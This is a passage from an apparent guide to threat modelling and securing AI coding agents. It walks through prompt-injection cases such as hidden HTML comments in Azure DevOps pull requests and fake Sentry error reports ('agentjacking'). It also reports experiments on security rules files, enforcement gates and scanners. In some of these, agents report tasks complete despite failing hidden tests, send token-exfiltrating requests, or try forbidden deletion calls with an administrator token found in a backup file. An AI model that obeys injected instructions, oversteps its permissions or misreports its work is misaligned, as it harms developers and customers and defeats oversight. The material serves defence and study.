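| Planted error report | Fake report → MCP server → agent → shell | Attacker's program runs with the developer's rights | Run commands in a sandbox that holds no credentials |
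| Altered build | Issue comment → agent edits build script → push → pipeline | Attacker gets the deployment keys or changes the product | Require a person's approval before changed build files run with secrets |
| Leaked private code | Issue comment → agent → token opens private repository → public reply | Private code becomes public | Use a token that works for this repository only |
| Poisoned rules file | Issue comment → agent edits AGENTS.md → later sessions | Attacker steers every later task | Have the sandbox make the file read-only |
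| Weakened product | Issue comment → agent removes an access check → merge | Customers see each other's orders | Review the whole change and run access tests the agent cannot edit |
| Accidental deletion | Ambiguous request → agent → shell | Developer loses uncommitted work | Let the agent work on a disposable copy |
| Password sent to provider | Password file → prompt → model provider | An outside company holds a working password | Store passwords outside the folders the agent can read |

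The order rests on judgments about who could start each attack and how much damage it would do before someone stopped it. Anyone with a GitHub account could try to steal the keys, and an attacker could use them within minutes. A weakened product is just as serious, but the change that weakens it has to get through review first. A team that doesn't review changes before merging should rank this threat higher.

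An attacker can keep trying until an injected instruction works, so the team should assume that the agent will eventually follow a hostile comment and rank threats by the damage that would follow.

The same assumption guides the choice of measures. An attack needs every link in its path, so the team looks for the link that is easiest to cut and that the attacker's text cannot restore. Limiting a token to one repository cuts a link in this way, because GitHub refuses requests to any other repository regardless of what the model outputs. Telling the agent to ignore instructions in comments does not, because the model may still follow them. One measure can also cut several paths. Moving the agent into a sandbox without credentials counters the planted error report, protects the cloud keys and limits what a malicious package could steal during installation.

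Some risks remain even with every measure in place, such as a harmful edit to the search function itself. The team should also record these risks and the name of whoever accepted them.

### When to repeat the exercise

The threat model goes out of date as soon as the setup changes. Connecting another MCP server adds a source of text and a set of tools. A token with broader permissions extends every attack path that uses it. Switching on automatic approval removes a check that the team may have relied on. Leath and Huang call the gap between the document and the real system "threat model drift" and consider it the main problem.

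TITO is an open-source scanner that draws up a threat model from a program's source code. When a developer proposes a change, TITO compares the threats before and after, lists only the new ones and can block the merge. On a sample AI assistant with five tools, a scan took about three seconds and found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. One threat was an unchecked path from a user's message through the model to a shell.

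TITO suits companies that build agents. It helps less with the setup in the example, where the dangerous change may be to a setting on one developer's laptop and never appear in a pull request. To cover such changes, someone has to keep a list of the agent's tools, tokens and network rules and review the threat model whenever the list changes.

### What the OWASP list and MAESTRO add

Two newer schemes try to fill STRIDE's gaps. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced the first in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Its ten categories are:

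1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse
3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure communication between agents
8. Cascading failures
9. Exploitation of human trust in agents
10. Rogue agents

The list is most useful for threats that someone using only the STRIDE categories might miss. The entry on human trust covers confident explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions. In the example, the agent could remove the access check and describe the change in the pull request as tidying up, and a busy reviewer might read only the description. The entry on memory covers notes that an agent keeps between sessions, which an attacker could poison just as they could a rules file.

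The categories overlap, however. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises goal hijack as malicious content altering an agent's objectives, and tool misuse as an agent misusing legitimate tools for reasons that include "poisoned inputs". A comment that makes the agent upload a key file fits both categories.

Even the incidents chosen to illustrate the list are hard to place. Sotiropoulos and colleagues file an exploit of GitHub's MCP server under supply chain vulnerabilities. In that 2025 demonstration, text in a public issue led an agent to publish data from private repositories, but nobody had tampered with a component. They file the Amazon Q incident under tool misuse, although an attacker had inserted a destructive prompt into the published extension, which looks much more like a supply chain attack. The overlap does little harm when a team uses the list as a reminder,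 but it matters when a team counts incidents by category, because two people could count the same incidents differently.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the other scheme, MAESTRO. Huang's original version divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. Each layer has its own list of threats. The team then looks for attacks that start in one layer and end in another.

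Applying the layers to the example shows two risks that the diagram treated too briefly. The first, in the foundation-model layer, is the model's origin. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned training data or a poisoned copy of a model can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. This risk matters most to a team that downloads an open model or trains its own, and filtering issue comments would not prevent it. The second, in the observability layer, is that the agent's logs may contain the passwords it read, which would give anyone with access to the logs a way into the database.

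MAESTRO is vague about which layer a threat belongs to. Huang lists tool misuse under layer 7, the agent ecosystem. A year later, Leath and Huang put tool execution in layer 3 and, elsewhere, the tools' effects in layer 4. Denial of service appears in several layers with much the same description. The layer numbers may also change, since the Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open review in June, has ten layers in three domains. A team that describes each threat by the path it takes won't have to relabel its threats if the numbering changes.

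Agentic Threat Modeling's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* begins with the business context and the architecture, then covers attackers, trust boundaries and the movement of assets before threats. The sequence is nearly the same as the one above, except that it has a separate step for attackers. That step is worth borrowing because, for issue 123, it would make the team distinguish between a stranger with a GitHub account, a contributor whose changes usually get merged, and an employee with a grudge.

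### A shortcut: the lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a quicker check than a full threat model for developers about to start an agent. An agent becomes dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An instruction hidden in the untrusted content can then get the agent to fetch the private data and send it to an attacker.

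The example has all three. Removing any one stops the theft, though none is free:

- **Private data.** The agent works in a temporary environment that contains only the public code, with a token for this repository alone. A hostile comment may still take control of it, but apart from that token there is nothing secret to steal.
- **Untrusted content.** The developer describes the crash in a new prompt, and the agent never opens the issue. This is harder than it sounds, because package documentation, error messages and web pages also contain outsiders' text.
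- **The outward channel.** The agent works without internet access except to the model provider, and a person checks and pushes the result. Blocking the internet alone would leave a gap, because a pull request in a public repository is itself a message that anyone can read.

When an agent works on a public issue, removing its access to private data is usually the least disruptive restriction, because the agent does not need private repositories to read the report and publish a fix.

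Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, turns a similar idea into a limit. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, it also needs human supervision or another reliable check. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes such as deleting a file, as well as sending data out.

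The trifecta covers data theft but not sabotage. An agent with no access to private data or the internet can still follow an instruction in a comment to remove an access check, and the damage reaches customers after the merge. The Rule of Two covers this only if the team counts the product's code as a sensitive system, which isn't an obvious choice for a public repository.

Both shortcuts also miss accidents. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes how an unclear request or a long conversation can lead an agent into a dangerous action without any attacker. An agent that has a shell and a database password but works only on trusted text passes both checks, and it can still delete the wrong table.

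An attack can also span sessions. Suppose an attacker's comment makes an agent add a line to AGENTS.md in a session without private data. The next day, the developer starts a new session with the cloud keys and only files the team trusts, including AGENTS.md. Each session looks acceptable by itself, but the second puts the attacker's instruction in the same prompt as the keys. Checking each session separately works only if the team treats anything that an exposed agent has written as untrusted until someone has reviewed it.

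### Two attacks from 2026

Two attacks that researchers disclosed in 2026 give the method a test, at least in hindsight.

The first concerns Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and running builds. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes an attacker who has access to one project and opens an ordinary-looking pull request there. Its description contains an HTML comment, which the web page doesn't display but Microsoft's MCP server passes to the agent. When a developer asked for a review, the agent followed the hidden instructions, used the developer's permissions to open a pipeline and a confidential wiki in another project, and posted the wiki's contents on the attacker's pull request.

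The setup had no boundary to keep the agent within one project. The attacker couldn't get from one project to the other, but the reviewer had access to both, and the agent had all the reviewer's rights for a job that concerned a single pull request. This is the same threat as the "leaked private code" row of the threat table, and the same measure, limiting the agent's credentials to one project, would have stopped the attack.

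The trifecta check would also have shown the risk if the team had counted a pull request comment as an outward channel. Blocking internet access would not have helped, because the data never left Azure DevOps.

The arrow in the diagram has to show what the agent receives. A diagram based on what the reviewer sees would have missed this attack, because the reviewer saw a harmless description. Microsoft had a defence called spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions. It applied this to pipeline and wiki content but not to the tool that returns pull request descriptions. Checking the crossings one at a time is a good way to find such an omission. The researchers noted that spotlighting makes injection harder but does not prevent it. Microsoft acknowledged the report.

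The other attack, "agentjacking", uses the error tracker Sentry. Websites that use Sentry contain a public key, called a DSN, so that visitors' browsers can report crashes. Anyone can copy the key from the page and send their own reports. According to *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026), the security company Tenet sent reports that imitated Sentry's layout and included a command presented as the fix. When a developer asks an agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server and runs the attacker's command with the developer's full rights.

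Here the team has to distinguish the server that sends a report from whoever wrote the text in it. The text in a Sentry report can come from anyone, but a team doing a quick threat model would mark the whole connection as trusted because the server is genuine and the company chose to install it. The table of crossings therefore has a column for who can influence each flow. The setup also lacked a boundary between reading a report and running a command, which a sandbox without credentials would have provided.

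Tenet reports a success rate of 85% against popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The attack worked even when the prompt told the agents to disregard untrusted data, which supports the rule of choosing measures that don't depend on the model's judgment. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with usable public keys. These organisations could receive a fake report, but some may have no agent that reads it. Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it benefits if the threat looks large, but the attack path requires no special assumptions.

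The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry acknowledged the problem, called it "technically not defensible" and declined to fix the root cause. Sentry instead added a filter for one string, which an attacker can avoid by writing a different one. Sentry has a point, because its product exists to collect text from strangers' browsers, but its decision leaves developers to break the attack path on their side.

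The trifecta is less helpful here than in the Azure case. Removing the outward channel would prevent the theft of keys, but the attacker's program would still run on the laptop, where it could change source files or wait for the network to come back. Once an attacker can execute code, the threat depends on what that code can reach, which a team can judge better from the list of assets than by counting the trifecta's three properties.

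### Whether threat modelling finds the threats

Studies of people who don't already know the attack are a fairer test of threat modelling, because hindsight makes the missing boundary easy to spot. In 2015 Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen published an experiment in which 57 master's students applied STRIDE to a system that experts had already analysed. About four fifths of the threats the students listed were valid, but they missed nearly two thirds of those the experts had found. So a beginner's finished threat table can be mostly correct and still omit many threats.

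In the best-known field study, published in 2018, Stevens and colleagues trained 25 employees of New York City's cyber defence agency in threat modelling. After 30 days, 20 of them were still using it in their daily work. Within 120 days, measures the participants designed had blocked 541 intrusion attempts and prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts. The study had no comparison group, so the staff might have introduced some of those measures without the training. They used a different method from STRIDE, and neither study involved AI agents.

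Leath and Huang describe their own experience of using TITO for automated threat modelling of agents. They report that it found critical problems in every agent with tool access that they scanned, and that developers began to add permission checks once they saw new threats listed on each pull request. They give no before-and-after defect counts and don't compare the scanner's findings with a person's review of the same code. A tool that reports a critical problem in every agent also can't help a team decide which agent to worry about. TITO produced 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent, and the system's owners still have to rank them, which is the step that depends most on knowing the business.

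## Telling the agent what security the code needs

A threat model sets out the policies that the code has to follow, but an agent can't follow a policy it hasn't been told about. The easiest remedy is to write the security requirements into the agent's instructions. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence about security to every LSCBench task, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers that were both functional and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. More than half still didn't work or weren't secure, though. In other experiments, longer instructions led agents to install extra packages or write code that failed its functional tests.

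### From one sentence to requirements for each task

A team can give an agent security requirements in four main ways. The table applies each to issue 123, the crash in the order search, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

| Form | Example | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence reminder | "Fix issue 123 and make sure the code is secure." | Nobody |
| Fixed block of requirements | "Use parameterised queries. Let users see only their own records. Read secrets from environment variables." | Whoever owns the prompt template |
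| Rules file | In AGENTS.md: "Call `orders_visible_to(user)` before returning any order." | The team, as the code changes |
| Requirements retrieved for the task | The agent sends the task to an MCP server, which returns its rules on database queries and access control | Whoever owns the collection of rules |

The reminder tells the agent to think about security but doesn't specify which orders a member of staff may see. A rules file can contain that policy, but the agent reads the same file for every task, even when some of the rules don't suit it. Retrieval is meant to select only the relevant rules, but it can select the wrong ones, and it adds another MCP server that the team has to trust.

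Teams can start with sample instructions from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025), which they can copy into a prompt or rules file. The instructions cover input checks, passwords and keys, dependencies, containers and typical mistakes in several programming languages. Balter and Wheeler (2025) explain in *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions* that models learn from a great deal of insecure code, so developers have to ask for secure code. OpenSSF advises teams to take only the parts that apply to their project, because irrelevant rules may lead a model to add unnecessary or even incorrect code to prevent attacks that can't happen.

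Project CodeGuard is a larger collection of rules, with scripts that convert them into the formats of different coding agents. Cisco released it as open source in October 2025 and gave it to an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, in February 2026, according to OASIS Open's *Cisco Donates Project CodeGuard to Coalition for Secure AI* (2026). A team can copy the rules into its repository or provide them to the agent through an MCP server. For teams that write their own rules, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Vibe Coding* proposes an eight-part structure for each rule, beginning with its security goal and what must not happen.

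### How much asking for security helps

The LSCBench rerun is the best evidence for a simple reminder about security. Wu and colleagues gave four of their six models all 450 tasks again, with one added sentence asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". They kept the same functional tests and attacks.

| Model | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, without reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder | Change in points |
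|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% | +21.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% | +16.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% | +15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% | +1.1 |

Without the reminder, less than nine points separated the best of the six models from the worst, so for three of these four models the reminder made more difference than switching to another model would have. The code also worked almost as often with the reminder as without it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the exception, and the rerun doesn't show why. Wu and colleagues audited its earlier failures and found calls to the wrong version of a library and ineffective input checks, so the model may have trouble building a defence even when the prompt asks for one.

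The gains depended on the type of weakness. The three models that improved reached about 50% on memory safety, path handling and deserialisation. They still almost always failed on server-side request forgery and information exposure. A reminder doesn't specify which addresses the server must refuse to contact or which settings are secret.

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) tested a longer set of security requirements on complete web applications. The 100 specifications ranged from a page that greets a visitor by name to platforms with several roles and workflows. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each built every application twice, once from the specification alone and once with a fixed paragraph of requirements added, including parameterised queries, strong password hashing, secure session cookies and access checks.

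Andročec ran the same set of scanners on all 400 applications. Claude Code's average fell from 20.2 findings per application to 13.2, and Codex's from 20.0 to 13.8. After adjustment for tool, programming language and application complexity, the rate ratio was 0.65 (95% interval 0.60 to 0.71), or about a third fewer findings. The median time to build an application rose from 180 to 350 seconds for Claude Code and from 129 to 168 seconds for Codex.

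About half of the findings came from a scan that only inspects an application's responses for problems such as missing security headers, and nobody checked whether an attacker could exploit them. Andročec checked that the applications started but not whether they met the full specification, so the experiment has no functional-and-secure rate. The block also seemed to help less as applications grew. It cut findings by 37% and 41% in the two simpler groups and by 30% and 26% in the two more complex ones, although the difference may be due to chance. One plausible reason is that much of the improvement came from settings that an application needs only once, whatever its size.

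Cisco's test of its own rules produced a similar reduction. Bartlett's *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer?* compares two simple GPT-5 agents on 2,717 short programming prompts. One agent could request any of 22 CodeGuard rules through an MCP server. Its code had 264 scanner findings, against 415 for the other agent, a reduction of 36%. The absolute change was smaller because most of the code had no findings even without the rules. In the largest set of prompts, the share of answers with no findings rose from 91.2% to 93.1%.

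One of Bartlett's examples shows why scanner findings need to be paired with functional tests. The prompt asked for code that decodes data from a request and turns it back into an object. Without the rules, the agent used Python's `pickle` format, which can run an attacker's code when it loads data. With the rules, it used JSON, which is much safer because loading it does not run code. But if existing clients send `pickle` data, the new code will reject all of it, and the scanner will count only the improvement. Cisco wrote the rules, and Bartlett's team designed one of the three sets of prompts to match them, though the reduction also appeared in the two outside sets.

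### Extra packages and stricter code

Andročec's paragraph of security requirements roughly doubled the average number of packages that the applications declared, from 3.2 to 6.3 for Claude Code and from 3.0 to 6.5 for Codex. Some of the packages served no purpose. Twenty of the specifications for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, described applications with no users, accounts or sessions. When the agents were given the security paragraph, 95% of the comparable applications built from these specifications included a login or session package, compared with 45% without it. The paragraph mentioned password hashing and session cookies, and the agents apparently treated these as features to build.

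The extra packages added known flaws. Serious findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54, but serious warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344. Warnings per declared package did not rise, so the total rose mainly because the applications had more packages.

The number of serious package warnings varied greatly with the packages the agents chose. Every serious warning that came only from newly added packages traced back to `bcrypt`, `connect-sqlite3` or `sqlite3`, which depend on a chain of build tools with published flaws. Other packages do the same jobs without those tools. The 12 applications that used only such alternatives had no serious package warnings, while the 67 that used at least one of the three problem packages averaged 5.1. The agents picked the packages themselves, so this was not a controlled test, but it suggests that a team should name the package it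 wants as well as the protection it needs, and audit whatever the agent installs.

Security requirements can also make code too strict for its tests. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) tried retrieving requirements for each task. An MCP server matches words in the task to a collection of requirements and returns the names of those that seem relevant, without any code. For a function that calculates the nth Fibonacci number, the server returned 15 base requirements on input checks and error handling. Claude Code then wrote a version that rejected any n above 100,000. Its version without the requirements had no upper limit, and when tested with 10¹⁵, it ran until the test system stopped it after 60 seconds.

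Farinha used Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code for 59 Python tasks from a benchmark called DualGauge:

| Share of tasks that pass | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| All security tests | 44.1% | 78.0% |
| All functional tests | 42.4% | 33.9% |
| All tests of both kinds | 20.3% | 30.5% |

The improvement in the security tests is statistically significant, but the increase in the functional-and-secure rate is not, because it amounts to only six tasks (p = 0.109). A language model, GPT-4o, judged the test results and was sometimes wrong. It marked every security test as passed for two programs that hadn't run.

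A second experiment avoided that problem by attacking the finished programs. It used 28 tasks from BaxBench, a benchmark in which models write the server side of web applications. Without the requirements, Claude Opus 4.5 produced 26 working applications, 17 of which withstood every attack. With the requirements, it produced 21 working applications, 18 of which withstood every attack. The share of working applications that were secure rose from 65% to 86%, but their number rose by only one.

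Six applications that had worked without the requirements failed with them. Two contained programming errors, and the other four were stricter than the tests allowed. One of these four would not start with the benchmark's 11-character secret key, and another required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used `pass1`. A login service rejected requests that contained the user's name because its specification listed only an email address and a password.

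Farinha attributes many such failures to the tests. That explanation is reasonable for the password, since no team should want a five-character minimum, but less convincing for the login service. Real clients also send fields that a specification doesn't mention, and users would see the rejection as a bug. Farinha also wrote the manual behind the requirements and built the server, and no outside expert has reviewed their content. Each task had only one attempt per condition. For these reasons, the experiments need repeating with another collection of rules.

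### When two rules conflict

A longer text has more room for contradictions. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a 278-word security rules file on Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. The agents worked on small Python web projects in areas such as payments and scheduling, each with a three-step task and hidden functional tests. They worked without a rules file, with the security rules, and with a neutral file of about the same length. Claude Code completed 20 projects and the others about 12 each.

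Automatic checkers flagged 31 places in the code. Dhuri reviewed each one without knowing which condition it came from and found that all 31 were false alarms. Because there were no real bugs of these kinds under any condition, the experiment couldn't show whether the rules in the file prevent them.

The file did lower one agent's pass rate on the hidden tests. Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 99.0% without the file and 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 points. The cause was a rule about idempotency keys, which are unique labels that let a server recognise a repeated request, such as a payment sent twice. The file required them for any handler that a client might retry. It also included an instruction to implement exactly what the task specified, and the tasks didn't specify these keys. Codex added the requirement to routes that the tasks hadn't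 named, so hidden tests failed because they never sent a key.

Codex's interpretation was defensible because the file also included an instruction to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. It wrote tests for that interpretation, and its code passed them. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported the task complete even though the code passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. A developer who relied on the agent's own tests would have missed the problem.

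Dhuri hadn't intended the rules to conflict. The main comparison ran each combination only once, and the 11 steps come from only four projects because later steps inherited the first mistake. That is too little data to estimate how often Codex would make this mistake, but it does show that agents can interpret the same file differently. A team should therefore test its rules with every agent it uses.

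### Knowing a rule without applying it

Even a clear rule doesn't always lead to secure code. KAUGE, the study by Patir and colleagues, compared models' scores on questions about secure coding with how often their code was both functional and secure. The gap averaged 47.9 percentage points on short programming tasks and 72.9 on web applications. The questions covered what a rule states, why breaking it is dangerous, how to apply it and when it is relevant. For C and C++ rules, the models did worst on the questions about why breaking a rule is dangerous.

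Sometimes a model doesn't apply a rule at all. One model in the study could explain that a program must escape user input before putting it in a web page, but wrote code that inserted the input unescaped.

In another task, the same model tried to apply the rule "validate input" but checked the wrong property. The program had to put a user's value into an HTTP header, the part of a web message that contains its settings. An attacker who includes a line break in the value can end the header and start a new one. The model's code checked only that the value was valid UTF-8, a standard way to encode text. Line breaks are valid UTF-8, so the attack still worked. A more specific rule, such as "reject line breaks in header values", would have made clear what to check.

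A model's security improvements can also break software. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini replaced the encryption method in one program with a more secure one, and the software that had to decrypt the result could no longer do so.

Patir and colleagues then added principles relevant to each task to the prompt. The secure share of working code rose by 12.4 points, but the functional-and-secure rate fell by 1.1 points because less of the code worked. A better working environment helped more. On the short tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's functional-and-secure rate was 60.5% with a plain prompt and 72.3% with a security prompt. It reached 91.6% when the model worked inside Codex, which provided files and a shell for building the program but no extra security knowledge.

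Wu and colleagues' reminder had a large enough effect to suggest that many of the original failures occurred because models did not apply defences they already knew. The reminder was a single sentence that described no particular flaw, so the models that improved must already have known the defences they added. Wu and colleagues take the failures that remained as a sign that models still lack secure-coding knowledge.

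### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Instructions | Tasks | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | One sentence | Code removed from real projects | Functional tests and attacks | Up 15.6 to 21.5 points for three models, 1.1 for a fourth |
| Andročec | Fixed block | New web applications | Scanner findings | About a third fewer |
| Bartlett | 22 rules available on request | Short pieces of code | Scanner findings | 36% fewer |
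| Farinha | Requirements retrieved per task | Short programs and web applications | A model's judgment in one test, attacks in the other | More secure, no clear change in the functional-and-secure rate |
| Dhuri | Rules file | Small web projects | Bugs confirmed by hand, functional tests | No bugs to prevent, one agent much less functional |

The results differ partly because the agents made mistakes at different rates without instructions. Most LSCBench answers contained a security flaw without the reminder, so there were many flaws it could prevent. Dhuri's small projects had no such flaws without a rules file, so even a perfect one would have shown no improvement.

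How much stated requirements help also depends on the type of task. An agent that builds a new application chooses every default setting, and a fixed block of requirements can influence all of those choices. Andročec expects less benefit when an agent changes logic in an existing project, and points to SusVibes, a benchmark of such changes, where hints about the vulnerability didn't solve the problem. The LSCBench result suggests that a reminder can still help in existing projects, because its tasks are also set in real projects and the reminder helped three models.

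The measures capture different improvements. Adding a security header to every page removes many scanner findings at once, but whether an attack succeeds depends on one particular flaw. Scanner counts also don't show whether the code has lost functionality, which is why experiments that measured functionality as well report more mixed results.

Wording also matters, and a long list of requirements is not necessarily better than a short one. In Farinha's BaxBench test, a prompt that named the exact weaknesses under test produced 23 working and secure applications out of 28, compared with 18 for the retrieved requirements. The difference could be due to chance, but one task shows how naming a weakness can help. The server returned 41 requirements for that task, but none mentioned text patterns that take extremely long to process, and the application was vulnerable to an attack that exploits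 them. When the prompt named this weakness, the application withstood the attack. Teams don't know in advance which attacks they will face, but they can use a threat model to choose which weaknesses to name.

Older models may also be less able to handle extra requirements. *RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 105 functions in real Java projects. General security guidelines often led to code that didn't compile, and they didn't reliably prevent flaws. Even without the guidelines, the best model passed the functional tests on only 16% of the tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gained least from the LSCBench reminder, was also the weakest of those four models at writing working code. Two cases can't establish a rule, but a model that struggles with the task itself would plausibly have trouble meeting further demands.

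### Writing and reviewing a rules file

These results support OpenSSF's advice to keep instructions concise, specific and relevant. For the order search, a rules file might look like this:

```markdown
# Security rules for this repository
- Pass values to SQL as parameters, as in db/query.py.
- Call orders_visible_to(user) before returning any order.
- Do not show SQL, file paths or stack traces in error pages.
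- Use argon2 to hash passwords. Ask before adding other packages.
- If a rule here conflicts with the task, stop and ask.
```

The second rule contains the policy that an agent could not work out from a bug report. The fourth names a package, so the agent doesn't have to choose one. The last rule might have prevented Codex's mistake with the idempotency keys, although none of these experiments tested such a rule.

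OpenSSF doesn't generally recommend telling the model to act as a security expert, because some experiments found that this often led to poor or worse results. It does recommend asking the model to review its answer and then improve it. When Patir and colleagues tested a similar method on short tasks, the share of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's working code that was secure rose from 71.3% to 95.8%, but the share of code that worked fell sharply, from 84.9% to 59.7%. The share that was both working and secure dropped slightly, from 60.5% to 57.1%. Anyone who uses this method should therefore rerun the functional tests after each revision.

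The OpenSSF sample also tells the agent to "run or simulate" security scanners until the code passes. Only actually running them is a useful check. A simulated scan is the model's prediction of what a scanner would report, so it is likely to miss the same flaws the model missed when it wrote the code.

A rules file needs the same review as code, because one changed line can affect every later session. The reviewer should look for rules that contradict each other or refer to code that no longer exists. The reviewer should also read the raw text, because rules files are usually in Markdown, and rendered Markdown doesn't display HTML comments. The attacker in the Azure DevOps case used these comments as a hiding place. Before merging a change to the rules, the team can run a few typical tasks with the old and new versions and compare the functional and security results.

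None of these experiments tampered with the rules file, but Dhuri tested a similar attack. In five projects, material that the agent had to read contained an instruction to send its access token to a certain address. With only the neutral rules file and nothing to block the request, agents contacted the address in 3 of 15 runs and sent the token in two of them. In all three runs, the instruction was in a documentation file or a data file. An agent has even more reason to follow an instruction in AGENTS.md, because it treats that file as coming from the team. Making the file read-only while the agent works, as in the threat model, prevents the agent from adding such an instruction itself.

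### What a gate adds

Dhuri also compared the rules file with an enforcement gate. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode were given tasks in which a forbidden action could get them past an obstacle. In one set of tasks, the approved address refused the agent's request, and the documentation described an old address that would work but was marked "do not use". In another, the agent's token had expired, and a more powerful one was in a file that the task didn't require. The gate filtered requests between the agent and a mock service, using a fixed list of forbidden requests and no language model. The agents' own permission prompts were off.

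In 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, an agent tried to do something forbidden. All five runs used OpenCode with DeepSeek, which sent 11 forbidden requests in total, and the gate blocked every one. Two of the five runs had a rules file and three did not.

One of these runs shows that a written rule doesn't guarantee an agent will follow it. The rules file required a second person to confirm any destructive action. OpenCode still sent seven requests to an address that deletes calendar data, one of them with an administrator's token from a backup file. After the gate blocked all seven, the agent noted in its final report that the rules also required a confirmation it didn't have.

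A mistake in Dhuri's run script limits the comparison. The plan was to run the agents with and without the gate, both with no rules file and with the security rules. But for the three kinds of task that involved network requests, the script ran these conditions only with the gate on, so the results don't show how often the rules file alone would have stopped an agent. The samples are also small, with 15 runs per condition for each kind of task, so the difference between three attempts without the file and two with it is not meaningful.

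The only runs without a gate on those tasks used the neutral file, and forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of the 45. The security rules may also have changed OpenCode's behaviour. Without the rules, in all five runs of one set, it used an access token it had found. With them, no such token reached the service, although the gate had to block one attempt.

A gate can enforce only limits that someone can list in advance as allowed or forbidden requests. "Never call the deletion address" is such a limit, so a team should put it in a gate and can repeat it in the rules file to save the agent a failed attempt. "Staff may see only their own customers' orders" describes how the finished program should behave, so a gate on the agent's requests can't check whether the new search function obeys it. Giving the agent this rule makes it more likely to write the access check, but someone still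 has to test the code to see whether it did.

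## Checking code and dependencies before they are merged

A written rule makes it more likely that the agent adds an access check to the order search, but only an examination of the finished change shows whether it did. Teams usually run several checks on a pull request, starting with cheap automatic ones and ending with a person. For issue 123, the sequence might look like this:

| Check | What it could catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
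|---|---|---|---|
| Secret scanning | The test database password pasted into a test file | A password that the program prints while running | Seconds per change |
| Static analysis | A customer name pasted into an SQL command | A missing rule about who may see which orders | Time spent on false alarms |
| Dependency audit | A library version with a published flaw | A malicious package that nobody has reported yet | Upgrades that break other code |
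| Tests and attacks | Orders that reach the wrong member of staff | Any attack that nobody thought to try | A test environment and someone to write the tests |
| Review by a second model | An access check lost in the rewrite | Flaws it notices but explains wrongly | A few cents to about five dollars per change |
| Human review | A change that makes no sense for the business | Edits far from the part under discussion | Hours of waiting |

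### Secret scanning and static analysis

A secret scanner checks each added line for known access key formats and long random strings. It should run before the push, because once a key is in a public repository's history, deleting it in the next commit doesn't help. The scanner only reads text, so it would have found nothing in the syft task from LSCBench, where the program published its own password in reports. The source code contained only the name of the password setting, not the password itself.

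Coding agents don't seem especially prone to hard-coding credentials. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests from five agents with pull requests from people. It found hard-coded credentials in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests, and the odds of finding them were significantly lower than in people's. No type of flaw was significantly more common in the agents' code than in people's.

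The simplest static analysis rules match patterns, and more advanced ones follow data from where it enters a program to where it could do harm. CodeQL could follow the customer's name from the search form into the text of an SQL command and report the line. It wouldn't report a missing call to `orders_visible_to(user)`, because no general-purpose rule covers that function. The team would have to write one. Patir and colleagues add that a scanner's coverage varies with the language, the framework and the rule set.

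In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to open-source projects to test how much the standard rules leave out. Most broke one of the project's own rules, such as a ban on code in the data layer importing code from the web layer. Nine free tools, including Semgrep and the free edition of SonarQube, found 8 of the 31 without special configuration. Few of the defects were security flaws, so this result does not measure how well the tools detect vulnerabilities, but a missing access check can also break a project's own rules. CodeAssure, a commercial checker, found all 31, but Wynter's company sells it and Wynter chose the defects.

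### How many alarms are real

Even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when few changes contain a flaw. Suppose a team checks 1,000 changes, 50 of which contain a flaw, with a scanner that catches 70% of the flawed changes and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. It flags 35 flawed changes and 95 clean ones, so only 35 of the 130 alarms, or about 27%, are real.

Now add a second check with the same accuracy, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's. The effect depends on how the team combines the two:

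| When the team raises an alarm | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Flawed changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
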